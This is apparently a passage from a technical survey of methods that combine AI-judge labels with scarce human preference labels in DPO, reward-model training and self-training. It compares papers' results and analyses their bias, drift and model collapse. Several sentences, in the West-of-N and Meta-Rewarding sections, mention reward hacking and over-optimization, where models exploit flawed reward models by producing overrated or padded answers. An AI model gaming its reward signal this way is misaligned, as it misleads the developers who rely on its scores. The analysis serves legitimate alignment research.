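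The human-labelled pairs also have to be representative. If annotators skip the pairs they find hard, the gap on the remaining pairs is weak evidence of the judge's errors on the hard ones. Song and colleagues found that when the chance of a missing label depends on what the label would have been, every method is biased, including using human labels alone. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications to AI evaluation assume that the choice of comparisons doesn't depend on earlier answers. Developers who use earlier labels to choose which pairs to send to people need one of the newer versions that allow for this.

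Training a reward model is also harder than estimating an average, because the model has to learn what people prefer on every kind of pair, while the example needs only one correction to one number. The correction is still unbiased for a rare topic such as home canning, but if 1% of pairs are on that topic, 1,000 human-labelled pairs will include only about ten for measuring the judge's error on it.

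### Debiased DPO

Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to the DPO loss. Their method, Debiased DPO, works as follows:

1. The judge labels N new pairs, and the developer averages the ordinary DPO loss over them.
2. The judge also labels the n human-labelled pairs. For each one, the developer computes the DPO loss twice, once with the judge's label and once with the human label.
3. The developer subtracts the second loss from the first and multiplies the difference by a weight w, which adjusts for differences in how the two sets of answers came about.
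4. The average of these weighted differences estimates the judge's bias. Training minimises the loss from step 1 minus this estimate.

Where the judge and the human agree, the difference in step 3 is zero. Suppose they disagree about the bread dough, with the human choosing answer A and the judge choosing answer B. With a scaled difference of 0.5 in favour of A, as in the earlier DPO example, the loss is 0.97 with the judge's label and 0.47 with the human's. The difference between the two losses always equals the scaled difference, here 0.5. Subtracting it rewards the model for moving further towards A.

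The ordinary DPO loss flattens out once the model clearly favours the chosen answer, but the correction keeps rewarding further movement at a constant rate. A model large enough to memorise individual pairs could therefore keep widening the gap between the answers in disputed pairs almost indefinitely. In the tasks for which they report the number of passes over the data, Xia and colleagues trained for only two or three, which limits this risk.

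The weight w matters when the human-labelled answers come from a different model than the new pairs, for instance because people compared them a year earlier. It is the probability that the model behind the new pairs would write both answers, divided by the probability that the model behind the human-labelled pairs would. If the newer model is twice as likely to write answer A and three times as likely to write answer B, the pair counts six times. These weights can become extreme because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model that is 5% more likely to produce each token of a 100-token answer is about 130 times as likely to produce the whole answer.

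Xia and colleagues also derive a bound on the average reward that the trained model loses compared with the best possible one. Up to a constant, it is:

(1/βε) × [ √(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in the weights) ]

The first term in the brackets is the random error from the model-labelled pairs. It grows with v, a measure of how flexible the model is, and shrinks as N grows. The second term is the random error from the human-labelled pairs, where ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree. A rate of 25% halves this term, as if there were four times as many human labels. The third term comes from errors in estimating w. It is zero if both sets of answers come from the same model, or if the developer knows the probabilities exactly. Because of the factor 1/β, the guarantee weakens as the penalty for leaving the starting model shrinks.

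The bound shows how the error changes with the amount of data, but it is useless for estimating how large the error is. One reason is that it divides by ε, a lower limit on the probability the reference model assigns to any answer. In the dough example, answer A had a log-probability of −60, so ε can be at most about 10⁻²⁶, and dividing by it gives an absurdly large number. Another reason is the missing constant. At 40% disagreement, the second term suggests that each human label counts as two and a half, but in the example above the full correction did worse than human labels alone.

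The theory also assumes that ν limits disagreement on each individual pair. Xia and colleagues consider this assumption mild for a judge trained on good human data. But people disagree with each other so often that even a judge that always gives the majority preference is unlikely to have a ν close to zero on ordinary preference data.

Their second method, Debiased IPO, does not use the Bradley-Terry model. It builds on identity preference optimization (IPO), which directly raises the probability that people prefer the model's answers to those of the reference model. During training, the model generates new answers, the judge compares them with the reference model's answers, and the method uses weighted human-labelled pairs to correct the judge's estimated win rate. The error bound multiplies the judge's error by the error in the weights, so two errors of 10% contribute about 1%. Xia and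 colleagues prove that the corrected estimate is more precise than one from human labels alone, but the proof requires the judge's probabilities to converge to the human ones, so it does not cover a judge with a lasting bias.

### Tests of the correction

In most tests of Debiased DPO, Xia and colleagues created the judge's labels by flipping 40% of the original labels at random. They then restored the true labels on a random 20% of the pairs and used these as the human-labelled set. Plain DPO trained on the mixture, in which about a third of the labels were wrong. In the last test, a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, supplied the judge's labels, and the larger Qwen3-30B replaced the human labellers. Their labels matched on 62.43% of pairs.

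The figures are win rates against reference answers. GPT-4o-mini judged the first three tests and Qwen3-30B the last. Temperature sets how random the model's sampling is.

| Test | Starting model | Plain DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, temperature 0.1 | 47.84% | 65.00% | 78.82% | 80.37% |
| Summarization, temperature 1.0 | 30.18% | 45.50% | 63.88% | 62.09% |
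| Dialogue, temperature 0.1 | 44.00% | 55.30% | 67.05% | 68.02% |
| Dialogue with weak judge, temperature 0.1 | 48.27% | 72.26% | 79.08% | 83.70% |

Debiased DPO beat plain DPO by a wide margin every time. For summarization at temperature 0.1, it closed 90% of the gap between plain DPO and training on all true labels. At temperature 1.0, it beat training on all true labels by almost two points, probably by chance.

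Three of the four tests use random label flips, so they don't test systematic bias, the problem the method is meant to solve. The fourth uses a weak judge, which is more realistic because a small model's errors probably follow a pattern. In that test the method closed only 60% of the gap, although the judge's disagreement rate was slightly lower than in the other tests (38% instead of 40%). Systematic errors may be harder to correct, but the tests also differ in other ways, including the source of the answers.

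Several other tests used model labels in place of human ones. GPT-4o-mini supplied the "human" labels for a task on writing positive film reviews, and language models supplied them throughout the Debiased IPO tests. In one of these, Qwen3-30B supplied the poor annotator's labels and gpt-oss-20b supplied the "human" ones. Such tests can show that the correction moves a model towards whichever labeller the developer trusts, but not how well it works with the disagreements and inconsistencies of real annotators. The random-flip experiments also didn't test the density-ratio weights, because the human-labelled pairs were a random part of the same dataset, so every correct weight was 1.

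The main text reports no DPO model trained on the human labels alone, which is its biggest gap. In the simple example, if 40% of the model labels are flipped at random and there are four model labels for every human one, the full correction has a standard error of 0.021, compared with 0.0145 for the 1,000 human labels alone. Training a language model is different from estimating an average, so this doesn't prove that the model labels were useless. But Debiased DPO may have beaten plain DPO mainly because it lets the human labels outweigh the noisy model labels, and a developer could get that effect by deleting the model labels.

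The Debiased IPO results make this more plausible. For summarization at temperature 0.1, plain IPO had a win rate of 66.19%, the debiased version 71.71%, and IPO on all true labels 85.28%. When Xia and colleagues added a term that gives the human-labelled pairs extra weight, the win rate rose to 77.55%, so the basic correction apparently did not make full use of those pairs.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, include the missing comparison, although for models that generate images. They use almost the same correction. In their main tests, people's choices label 1,250 pairs of images, and a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, labels another 3,750. The scores below come from PickScore, a model trained on human choices between images:

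| Image model and dataset | 1,250 human labels alone | Pooled labels | Debiased | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, FiFA | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, FiFA | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPDv2 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.61 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, HPDv2 | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

The correction beat human labels alone in all four cases, so the model labels helped here. The gains on HPDv2 were very small, but so were the gains from quadrupling the human labels, which suggests that there was little more to learn from this dataset. The judge was also fairly good, agreeing with people on about 80% of pairs.

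Pham and colleagues then replaced it with CLIP, an older image-text model that agreed with people only about half the time. With a useless judge, the corrected model should score roughly the same as a model trained on human labels alone. In three of the four cases, the two scores were within 0.04. The exception was Stable Diffusion 1.5 on FiFA, where the corrected model scored 21.90, compared with 21.76 for human labels alone. The judge's labels can hardly explain that gain.

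They also varied the number of model labels while keeping about 1,200 human ones. With pooled labels, the score peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 model-labelled pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000. With the correction, it stayed between 21.89 and 21.96. Systematic bias would produce the decline seen with pooled labels, since purely random errors should do less harm as the dataset grows.

Pham and colleagues warn against using the correction with self-training, in which the model being trained also supplies the labels. If the model has already learned the human-labelled pairs, its labels for them will match the human labels and the measured bias will shrink to zero. In their tests, self-training still beat human labels alone, but only by 0.04 to 0.08.

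### Correcting only part of the bias

The precision of an unbiased correction is limited by how precisely it measures the judge's error. In the example with 10% disagreement, the best weight gave a standard error of 0.0098 with 9,000 model labels, and unlimited model labels would lower it only to 0.0092. Frankel and colleagues prove that the same kind of floor applies to each training step, and that only more human labels can lower it.

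Their method, ABC-Align, gets below the floor by leaving some of the bias in place. At each step, training computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the model. ABC-Align combines three of them:

(1 − a − b) × gradient from judge labels on human-labelled pairs
+ a × gradient from human labels on the same pairs
+ b × gradient from judge labels on new pairs

Setting a to 1 removes the judge's bias completely, and b then plays the role of λ. Setting a to 0 and b to 1 uses only the judge's labels on new pairs. In between, a share 1 − a of the bias remains. With plenty of model labels, the value of a with the smallest expected squared error is:

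a = B² / (B² + S/n)

Here B is the size of the judge's bias, and S is the part of the variation in human labels that the judge's labels can't predict. When the bias is large, an almost full correction is best. When the bias is small and there are few human labels, a full correction would add more error from noise than it would remove from bias.

Suppose only 50 human labels are available to correct the better judge from the example, which has a rate of 0.66 instead of 0.70. The formula gives a = 0.49, so the best estimate removes about half the bias. Its typical error is 0.029, compared with 0.041 for the best unbiased correction, 0.040 for the judge alone and 0.065 for the human labels alone. For the judge with a bias of 0.30, a would be 0.96.

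However, the developer doesn't know B in advance. With 50 human-labelled pairs, the measured bias has a standard error of 0.044, which is larger than the true bias of 0.04. ABC-Align therefore adjusts a and b during training by comparing the gradients from human and judge labels. *DIAL* (2026) describes a similar approach for judges whose position bias has already been removed. It shifts the weights towards human data when the judge is unreliable.

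Frankel and colleagues first trained reward models on Skywork, a public set of preference pairs, with random flips standing in for judge errors. When 1% of pairs kept their original labels and the judge was wrong on 20% of the rest, ABC-Align reached a held-out accuracy of 0.77. An earlier unbiased method, PP-SSL, reached 0.70, and the trusted labels alone 0.64. They then replaced the flips with the labels of real models, some of which had systematic biases towards certain styles. With 5% trusted labels, the accuracies were:

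| Source of judge labels | Agreement with trusted labels | Trusted labels alone | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B reward model | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B reward model | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2-large reward model | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Untrained scoring layer | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

This is better evidence than random flips provide, and it includes the baseline that Xia and colleagues left out. Pooling helped with the two better judges and hurt with the two worse ones, while ABC-Align came first each time. Two results are odd. ABC-Align did better with the second judge than with the first, even though the first agreed more often with the trusted labels. It also gained five points from the labels of an untrained scoring layer, which matched the trusted labels no more often than chance.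 Such labels should contain little or no information about preferences. Mixing them in may have kept the model from overfitting the few trusted labels, or the results, which the table reports without margins of error, may simply vary by several points from run to run.

The DPO test used UltraFeedback with 10% of the labels flipped at random. With 5% trusted labels, held-out accuracy was 0.64 for those labels alone, 0.67 for pooled labels, 0.69 for PP-SSL and 0.72 for ABC-Align. Frankel and colleagues treat the original labels as human, but they come from a language model's ratings, so this result isn't about human preferences either. ABC-Align's five-point lead over pooling is also surprising, because about nine in ten of the pooled labels were correct and the errors were random. They don't report a run on all the original labels, which would have shown how much improvement was possible.

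The n in the formula is the number of human-labelled pairs in a single training step, not in the whole dataset, and the reward-model runs used 16 per step. With the better judge from the example, 16 pairs would give a = 0.23, so each step would leave over three-quarters of the bias in place, even if the developer had thousands of human labels. Noise partly averages out over many steps, but a bias that points the same way each time does not. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains and describe a version that subtracts a running estimate of it at every step, but the training runs they report use the simpler version.

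## Experiments in which a model trained on human labels labels new pairs

Debiased DPO and ABC-Align compare a judge's labels with human ones while training runs. Self-training does without that comparison. It spends all the human labels on building the judge and then trusts the judge with everything else:

1. A developer trains a reward model, the teacher, on the seed set.
2. The language model writes two or more new answers to each of many prompts.
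3. The teacher scores them, and the higher-scoring answer becomes the chosen one.
4. The developer trains a new reward model (the student), or the language model itself, on the new pairs, usually together with the seed set.

Human judgement reaches the new pairs only through the teacher's parameters. If the teacher learned from the seed pairs to score specific advice above vague advice, it will apply that rule to thousands of prompts for which nobody has compared answers. But the new labels can't add any information about people's preferences to what the teacher already had after step 1. Suppose the seed set has no pairs on home canning, and the teacher gives a high score to a cheerful recipe that leaves out a safety step. Self-training will then add a thousand canning pairs with the same mistake and no evidence against it.

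Self-training can still improve a model. The student trains on far more answers than the seed set contains, including on-policy answers, while seed pairs often come from other models. The language model has also learned a good deal during pretraining about what makes an answer good, and a few human labels may be enough to elicit that knowledge.

### West-of-N

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) changed steps 2 and 3 by pairing the highest- and lowest-scored of 64 answers to each prompt. An optional filter then keeps the pairs on which the teacher is most confident.

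Pairing the best-scored answer with the worst-scored one reduces label errors because their scores are far apart. Suppose, for example, that the quality of answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the teacher's score is the quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The teacher then picks the better of two random answers 75% of the time. When the pair is the best-scored and worst-scored of 64 answers, the teacher is right more than 99% of the time.

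However, half of that gap is error. The top answer's average score of about 3.3 comes equally from quality and overrating. If the overrating comes from a length bias, the chosen answers will be much longer than the rejected ones, and the student will learn to reward length even though almost all the labels are correct.

Large pools also make the teacher's rare mistakes more frequent. Suppose one answer in 200 has a feature that the teacher greatly overrates, such as a claim that professional bakers recommend the method. A random pair includes such an answer 1% of the time, but a pool of 64 includes one 27% of the time, and the overrated answer then nearly always gets the highest score. A label audit would miss most of these cases because the overrated answer is paired with the worst-scored of the 64, which even an average answer beats about nine times in ten.

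This is reward-model over-optimization, in which true quality falls if the search for high scores goes far enough. Pace and colleagues cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) on this problem and say it could appear in their method at large pool sizes, though they saw no sign of it at sizes up to 64. They also prove that if the teacher's predicted probability is off by at most ε for every possible pair, the label is right with a probability of at least 1 − 2ε as the pool grows. This assumption rules out wildly overrated answers. If the largest error is 0.25, the theorem guarantees only that the label is right with a probability of at least 50%.

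The experiments used three datasets: 64,000 pairs of Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and 170,000 pairs of chatbot answers, both with human labels, and UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings. The teacher learned from half of the pairs, and the prompts of the other half served as the source of new ones. Human and self-labelled pairs each made up half of the student's training data. On TL;DR, the results were:

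| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy on held-out human labels | Win rate of its pick from 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Half the human labels | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus plain self-training on random pairs | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best-scored answer with a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best-scored answer with the worst-scored | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Plain self-training did slightly worse than no augmentation. To calculate the win rates, another model compared each selected answer with an ordinary one. This evaluator was trained on separate human labels but agrees with people on only 71% of TL;DR pairs.

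The main claim is that West-of-N helps at least as much as adding a similar amount of human data. It raised accuracy by up to 2.3 points, compared with about one point for doubling the human labels. Pace and colleagues suggest that this is because many of the human-labelled answers were unlike the ones the language model writes. Another reason may be that the teacher reads both answers side by side, which tends to be more accurate than scoring them separately, as the student and the baseline do. On TL;DR the teacher and the student were both 72.5% accurate, so the student may only have caught up with the teacher. Teachers that scored answers separately produced smaller gains.

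Keeping only the pairs with the most confident labels raised accuracy and improved the picks. Dropping the pairs that the language model was least likely to write raised accuracy less but improved the picks more. Confidence filtering had hurt when Stiennon and colleagues tried it on human labels. Pace and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because a human label on a close pair is still evidence of what people want, whereas the teacher's label is little more than a guess.

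### Three methods that repeat the process

Once the language model has improved, it can write new answers for another round of labels. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model to both write and label the answers. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a model write reasoning and scores for answers that humans had ranked, and kept only those that agreed with the human ranking. In each round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a pair. The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

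GPT-4 preferred the model after one round to the model before it on 55.5% of prompts and the earlier model on 11.7%, with ties on the rest. The second round brought a similar gain (47.7% to 12.5%). Yuan and colleagues also judged responses to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written each one, and later models again did better. The model's own judgments agreed with human rankings on 78.7% of pairs before the first round, 80.4% after it and 81.7% after the second. These gains could be due to chance, since the test set has only 541 examples. Agreement had risen much more, from 65.1% to 78.7%, after the addition of the judging examples, which contained human information.

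The model was still improving after two rounds, though Yuan and colleagues expect the gains to level off eventually. As a side effect, the average answer grew 42% longer in the first round and another 64% in the second. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, also fell from 57.5% to 53.1%, as did scores on three of the four other benchmarks of this kind in the paper's table. Yuan and colleagues describe these scores as roughly unchanged.

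In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) started from 2,000 preference pairs. They describe the pairs as human-annotated, but the pairs come from UltraFeedback, so the labels are GPT-4's preferences. After DPO on those pairs, the model answers each new prompt twice. The method labels as preferred the answer whose probability has risen more, relative to the model before any preference training. Dividing by that earlier probability removes the model's general tendency to favor common phrasing and leaves the change due to the seed labels. In a test of the second round, labels from this ratio led to a win rate of 15.1%, compared with 12.8% for labels from probability alone. The training loss also treats the least confident 10% of labels as only 90% certain.

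Three rounds used 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 prompts. The test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 model. Mistral 7B's win rate rose from 7.7% with the seed pairs alone to 21.1%. Zephyr, which uses the same base model and all of UltraFeedback, reached 10.0%. After a correction for answer length, Mistral 7B's gain was smaller, from 9.0% to 15.4%. Llama 3 8B's gain over the seed pairs alone was 9.5 points before the correction and only 0.9 points after it.

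*Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes SynPO, which uses no human comparisons. Its seed data are 18,000 prompts with answers by GPT-4 Turbo. In each round, a copy of the starting model learns to turn the current model's answers into GPT-4 Turbo's. This copy then rewrites the current model's answers to 50,000 new prompts. The rewritten answer becomes the chosen one and the starting model's answer the rejected one. A separate reward model scores both, and only pairs with a large score gap are kept.

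After four rounds, the length-controlled win rate had risen from 5.4% to 32.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 6.6% to 34.0% for Mistral 7B. The models were learning to write like GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge. Training Llama directly on the seed answers, without any new prompts, raised its win rate to 24.6%, almost three-quarters of the four-round gain. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, both models scored highest in the third round.

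Dong and colleagues also ran the Self-Rewarding method for four rounds, with GPT-4 Turbo's data in place of the human seed data. Mistral's length-controlled win rate rose from 19.5% after the first round to 22.4%, 24.6% and 26.1% after the next three, with smaller gains each time.

### Labelling single answers

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, apply self-training to answers that have no partner to compare them with. Ordinary collections of questions and answers are full of these. The method, SSPO, works in four steps:

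1. The language model scores the chosen and rejected answers of the labelled pairs. An answer's score is its average log-probability per token, times a constant.
2. A smoothed curve describes the scores of the chosen answers, and a second curve those of the rejected ones.
3. The threshold goes where it would misclassify the fewest answers. Unpaired answers above it count as good and those below it as bad.
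4. Training starts on the labelled pairs and gradually shifts towards the unpaired answers. The threshold moves as the scores change.

Lee and colleagues present a theorem as a conceptual foundation for the method. Under very strict conditions, some threshold separates all the chosen answers from all the rejected ones with high probability. For 611 pairs and a probability of 95%, the average scores of the two groups would have to be about nine standard deviations apart. In practice, the method only needs a threshold that is right more often than not. But using one threshold for all prompts requires scores that are comparable across prompts, which preference pairs can't ensure.

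The main test used 611 pairs, 1% of UltraFeedback, and 20,786 unpaired answers. With Mistral 7B, SSPO had a length-controlled win rate of 26.7%, compared with 17.0% for DPO on the same pairs and 18.2% for Spread Preference Annotation. With ten times as many pairs, SSPO reached 30.0%. With Llama 3 8B and 1% of the pairs, it scored 14.8%, slightly below the 14.9% of an earlier self-training method. GPT-4 had labelled the pairs, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results.

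It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the labels, because none of the baselines simply trains a model to imitate the same unpaired answers. In one example from the paper, SSPO's answer copies the list format of an unpaired one. A toy experiment, in which the task was to prefer the shortest of ten words to the longest, raises the same doubt. With ten labelled pairs, half of them deliberately swapped, SSPO was right 75.7% of the time. Labels that are wrong half the time hold no information about the rule, so the result must have another cause, perhaps luck or the language model's tendency to assign higher probability to short words.

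### When the human labels must stay private

The prompts in a seed set may include health problems or other personal details, and people's choices can reveal their beliefs. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) uses self-training to produce a dataset that developers can share in place of the original. It aims for differential privacy, which limits how much any single entry can affect the result. Adding or changing one entry can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The factor is 7.4 at ε = 2 and 55 at ε = 4, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

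For each private pair, the method subtracts the rejected answer's embedding from the chosen answer's and compresses the difference to 20 numbers. It sorts the pairs into five clusters, since people want different things, and fits a simple reward model with 20 weights to each cluster. All these steps add random noise to hide individual entries. A language model then writes five answers to each public prompt. The method draws one of the five reward models at random, in proportion to cluster size, to pick the best and worst answers. Human preferences therefore affect the new dataset through 100 noisy weights, the cluster sizes and the rule for compressing embeddings.

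In the main tests, Pythia-2.8B first learned to imitate the chosen answers, then trained on the pairs with DPO. GPT-4o compared its answers with the ones people had preferred. On Anthropic's human comparisons, the model won 56.5% of the time after training on synthetic data at ε = 2, and 38.7% after training on the real data without privacy protection.

Most of this advantage came from imitating a capable chat model's synthetic answers, not from preferences. Imitation alone brought the model to 55.2%, and DPO then added only 1.3 points, compared with 6.7 on the real data. The results also depend heavily on which model writes the answers. When Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote them, the synthetic data did worse than real data for two of three trained models, in one case by 42.3% to 59.1%. Gao and Yang report that their method keeps its lead over private training on the real data when both use the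 same prompts or the same answer-writing model, so better answers may not explain the whole advantage.

The privacy protection worked. An attack that tries to detect whether a pair was in the training data did no better than guessing against models trained on the synthetic pairs, but had some success against models trained on the real pairs, even with private training. Because the prompts are public, anyone can also show the synthetic pairs to new annotators. This would directly test whether 100 weights are enough, but Gao and Yang rely on GPT-4o instead.

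### How a small error grows

Suppose people prefer a concise answer to a padded one with the same content by 52% to 48%. In a seed set of 200 such pairs, the padded answer would win most of the pairs by chance about one time in four. Suppose this happens and the teacher learns a 52% preference for padding, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.08.

In the ideal solution behind DPO, with β at 0.1, this gap multiplies the odds of a padded answer by e^(0.08/0.1), or 2.2. If each round uses the latest model as its reference, as Spread Preference Annotation does, the factor applies again every time:

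| Share of padded answers | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher prefers padding 52% to 48% | 20% | 36% | 55% | 73% |
| People's true preference, 48% to 52% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2% |

Real training usually stops well short of the ideal solution, so the drift would be slower than calculated. But the calculation also ignores that the teacher always labels the likelier winner as chosen, which speeds up the drift. A teacher that gives the padded answer a 52% chance of winning labels it as chosen every time. If these labels make up half of the next training set and the seed pairs the other half, padding wins on 76% of the pairs and the score gap rises from 0.08 to 1.15. Keeping the seed pairs limits the damage, since without them padding would win on every pair.

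*Why Self-Rewarding Works*, a 2026 paper, describes a loop without preference labels, in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current model. In theory, applying the same ideal solution with β at 1 squares every probability and rescales the results. Three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% move to 66%, 24% and 11% after one round, and after three rounds the first has 98%. Like a majority vote, this helps on questions that the model usually gets right, but it eliminates rare correct answers on the others. In the extreme case, which researchers call model collapse, repeated training on a model's own output removes the less common kinds of answer until little variety is left.

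The experiments stop after two to four rounds, which is too early to see a collapse. They do show some measures turning:

| Measure | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread Preference Annotation, raw win rate | 7.7% | 11.9% | 19.9% | 21.1% | |
| Spread Preference Annotation, length-controlled | 9.0% | 10.6% | 16.2% | 15.4% | |
| SynPO with Mistral, length-controlled | 6.6% | 13.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% | 34.0% |
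| SynPO with Mistral, Arena-Hard | 2.0% | 9.8% | 20.8% | 24.1% | 22.8% |
| Self-Rewarding, judge's agreement with people | | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |
| Meta-Rewarding, judge's agreement with people | | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |

The small drops in the second and fourth rows could be due to chance. In Spread Preference Annotation, for example, different seed sets changed the length-controlled rate after two rounds by up to 2.6 points. The raw rate varied much less, so its rise in the third round is probably real. Growing response length would explain why only the raw rate rose.

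The last two rows are the most informative because they use human choices. They come from *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which repeated the Self-Rewarding method and added a third role, in which the model judges its own judgements and learns from the result. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it added this role because a judge that stops improving limits the feedback and encourages reward hacking. With the extra role, agreement reached a higher peak but still fell after the second round. This fits the argument that another layer of self-made labels contains no new human information.

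Between the second and fourth rounds of the Self-Rewarding run, the judge's agreement with people fell while the average score on MT-Bench, which a model grades, rose from 7.89 to 8.03, so the decline would have been easy to miss. Length can't explain the difference, because the run included a control on length and answers didn't get longer. The judge that Yuan and colleagues trained did improve, but they stopped after two rounds.

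In repeated rounds of West-of-N, too, the accuracy gains on human-labelled pairs shrank, while the evaluator gave increasingly high ratings to the answers the reward model picked. Pace and colleagues see this as a benefit of training on the model's own answers, which the human-labelled pairs don't resemble. They may be right, since their evaluator learned from separate human labels, but only human comparisons of those answers could rule out a bias shared by the evaluator and the reward model.

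### What can stop the drift

Fresh human labels help most when they cover the latest model's answers. Old pairs may contain few of the padded answers that now dominate, or none of the tricks that a later model has learned. Pace and colleagues point to Llama 2, whose developers kept collecting human comparisons of answers from the newest version. People also still help label pairs in RLTHF, which sends them the hardest ones, and in the 40-million-pair Skywork pipeline.

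Adding fresh human labels to the pool is rarely enough to correct the teacher's bias. In the padding example, the teacher always picks the padded answer and people pick it 48% of the time, so the concise answer wins a majority only if people supply more than 96% of the labels. Discovering the problem takes far fewer human labels. If people label 50 pairs that differ mainly in padding, they will disagree with the teacher on about half of them. The developer can then relabel such pairs or subtract the measured bias, provided the teacher hasn't trained on the labels used to measure it. Catching the error before the first round would be much harder, because measuring a 52% preference to within two points takes about 2,400 comparisons.

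An outside reward model can replace human labellers if it doesn't share the teacher's mistakes and still works on the new answers. Kim and colleagues tested this by labelling pairs with a fixed reward model, PairRM. The resulting model had a length-controlled win rate of 11.9%, compared with 15.4% for their own method. They suspect that PairRM became less reliable as the answers moved away from its training data. But the model's raw win rate was 9.5%, lower than its length-controlled rate, so its answers apparently didn't grow longer.

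The quality of the outside check may also matter. In SynPO, PairRM filtered the pairs for Mistral, whose accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 34.7% to 31.1%. Llama had a larger and better filter, and its accuracy rose from 51.9% to 55.7%. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the filter, although the two models also differ in other ways. For maths problems, a program can instead compare the final answer with a known solution, and that check stays equally reliable however much the model has changed.

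Restarting from the original model also limits drift without new labels. SynPO does this in every round instead of continuing to train the latest model. In the padding example, a teacher with a constant 52% preference would then produce 36% padded answers in every round, rather than a share that compounds to 73% by the third.

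## Experiments in which the better answer is fixed when the pair is written

In self-training, a teacher compares two answers to decide which is better. Pairs labelled by construction don't need that comparison, because the label comes from the instruction to write a better or worse answer.

An edit sometimes fails to make the intended change. A model told to make answer A about dough less complete might drop only a polite opening sentence, which leaves two equally good answers and a label no better than chance. An edit can also make the intended change but alter something else too. A model told to make answer A more complete might add six further causes, each under its own heading. People may well prefer the new version, so an audit would find nothing wrong with the label. But the chosen answer is now also longer and more heavily formatted, and the pair gives the reward model no way to separate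 the effects of these changes. Adding edits that make answers less complete doesn't fix this, because they usually make the rejected answer shorter. If nine in ten completeness edits change the length in this way, a reward model that only counts words will get 90% of these pairs right.

### RMBoost

Shen and colleagues compared RMBoost with three other ways of adding synthetic pairs to human-labelled ones. When RMBoost makes an answer worse, the language model chooses from a list which few aspects to worsen. For long answers to factual questions, the list was relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, and the instructions also included a human-written reference answer.

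PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, wrote the synthetic data. The table shows how often smaller reward models predicted human choices on pairs they hadn't seen:

| Reward model and dataset | Human labels alone | Plus pairs labelled by a judge | Plus West-of-N | Plus RLCD | Plus RMBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano-1, long answers | 63.67% | 61.33% | 60.94% | 64.06% | 67.97% |
| Gemini Nano-2, long answers | 67.58% | 65.23% | 65.63% | 66.80% | 68.36% |
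| PaLM 2-XXS, long answers | 70.31% | 64.06% | 67.17% | 70.31% | 75.00% |
| Gemini Nano-1, summaries | 74.61% | 73.83% | 75.00% | 76.56% | 77.34% |
| Gemini Nano-2, summaries | 80.47% | 79.69% | 80.08% | 81.26% | 82.81% |
| PaLM 2-XXS, summaries | 71.48% | 70.31% | 71.09% | 72.27% | 72.66% |

Pairs labelled by a judge lowered accuracy every time, and West-of-N pairs lowered it in five of six cases. RMBoost raised it every time, by 0.8 to 4.7 points. Almost all of these accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each comes from only 256 test pairs. Each figure would then have a margin of error of five or six points, so the consistency of the gains is better evidence than the size of any single gain.

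When Shen and colleagues replaced the list of aspects with a plain request for a good or bad response, accuracy on long answers with Nano-1 fell from 67.97% to 63.67%, the same as with human labels alone. Synthetic data made up 30–50% of the training data in the main tests. In a pilot study, using seven synthetic pairs for every human-labelled one made the reward model worse. Training on synthetic pairs alone was generally worse than training on human labels.

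A judge model then checked the pairs and removed the roughly 25% whose planned label it disagreed with. A judge can remove that many pairs even when few labels are wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 planned labels are wrong and the judge is right on 80% of pairs. It then removes 40 of the wrong labels and 190 of the right ones, which is 23% of the data. The share of wrong labels falls from 5% to 1.3%, but most of the discarded pairs had correct labels. That may be why skipping the filter lowered scores so little, by at most 1.2 points on any of the three datasets in that test.

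The same check removed less than 5% of the RLCD pairs. Shen and colleagues think this is because RLCD changes one aspect at a time, but their RLCD instructions for long answers list all three aspects. A more likely reason is that an answer written to be bad is easy to tell from one written to be good.

### Pairs that should end in a tie

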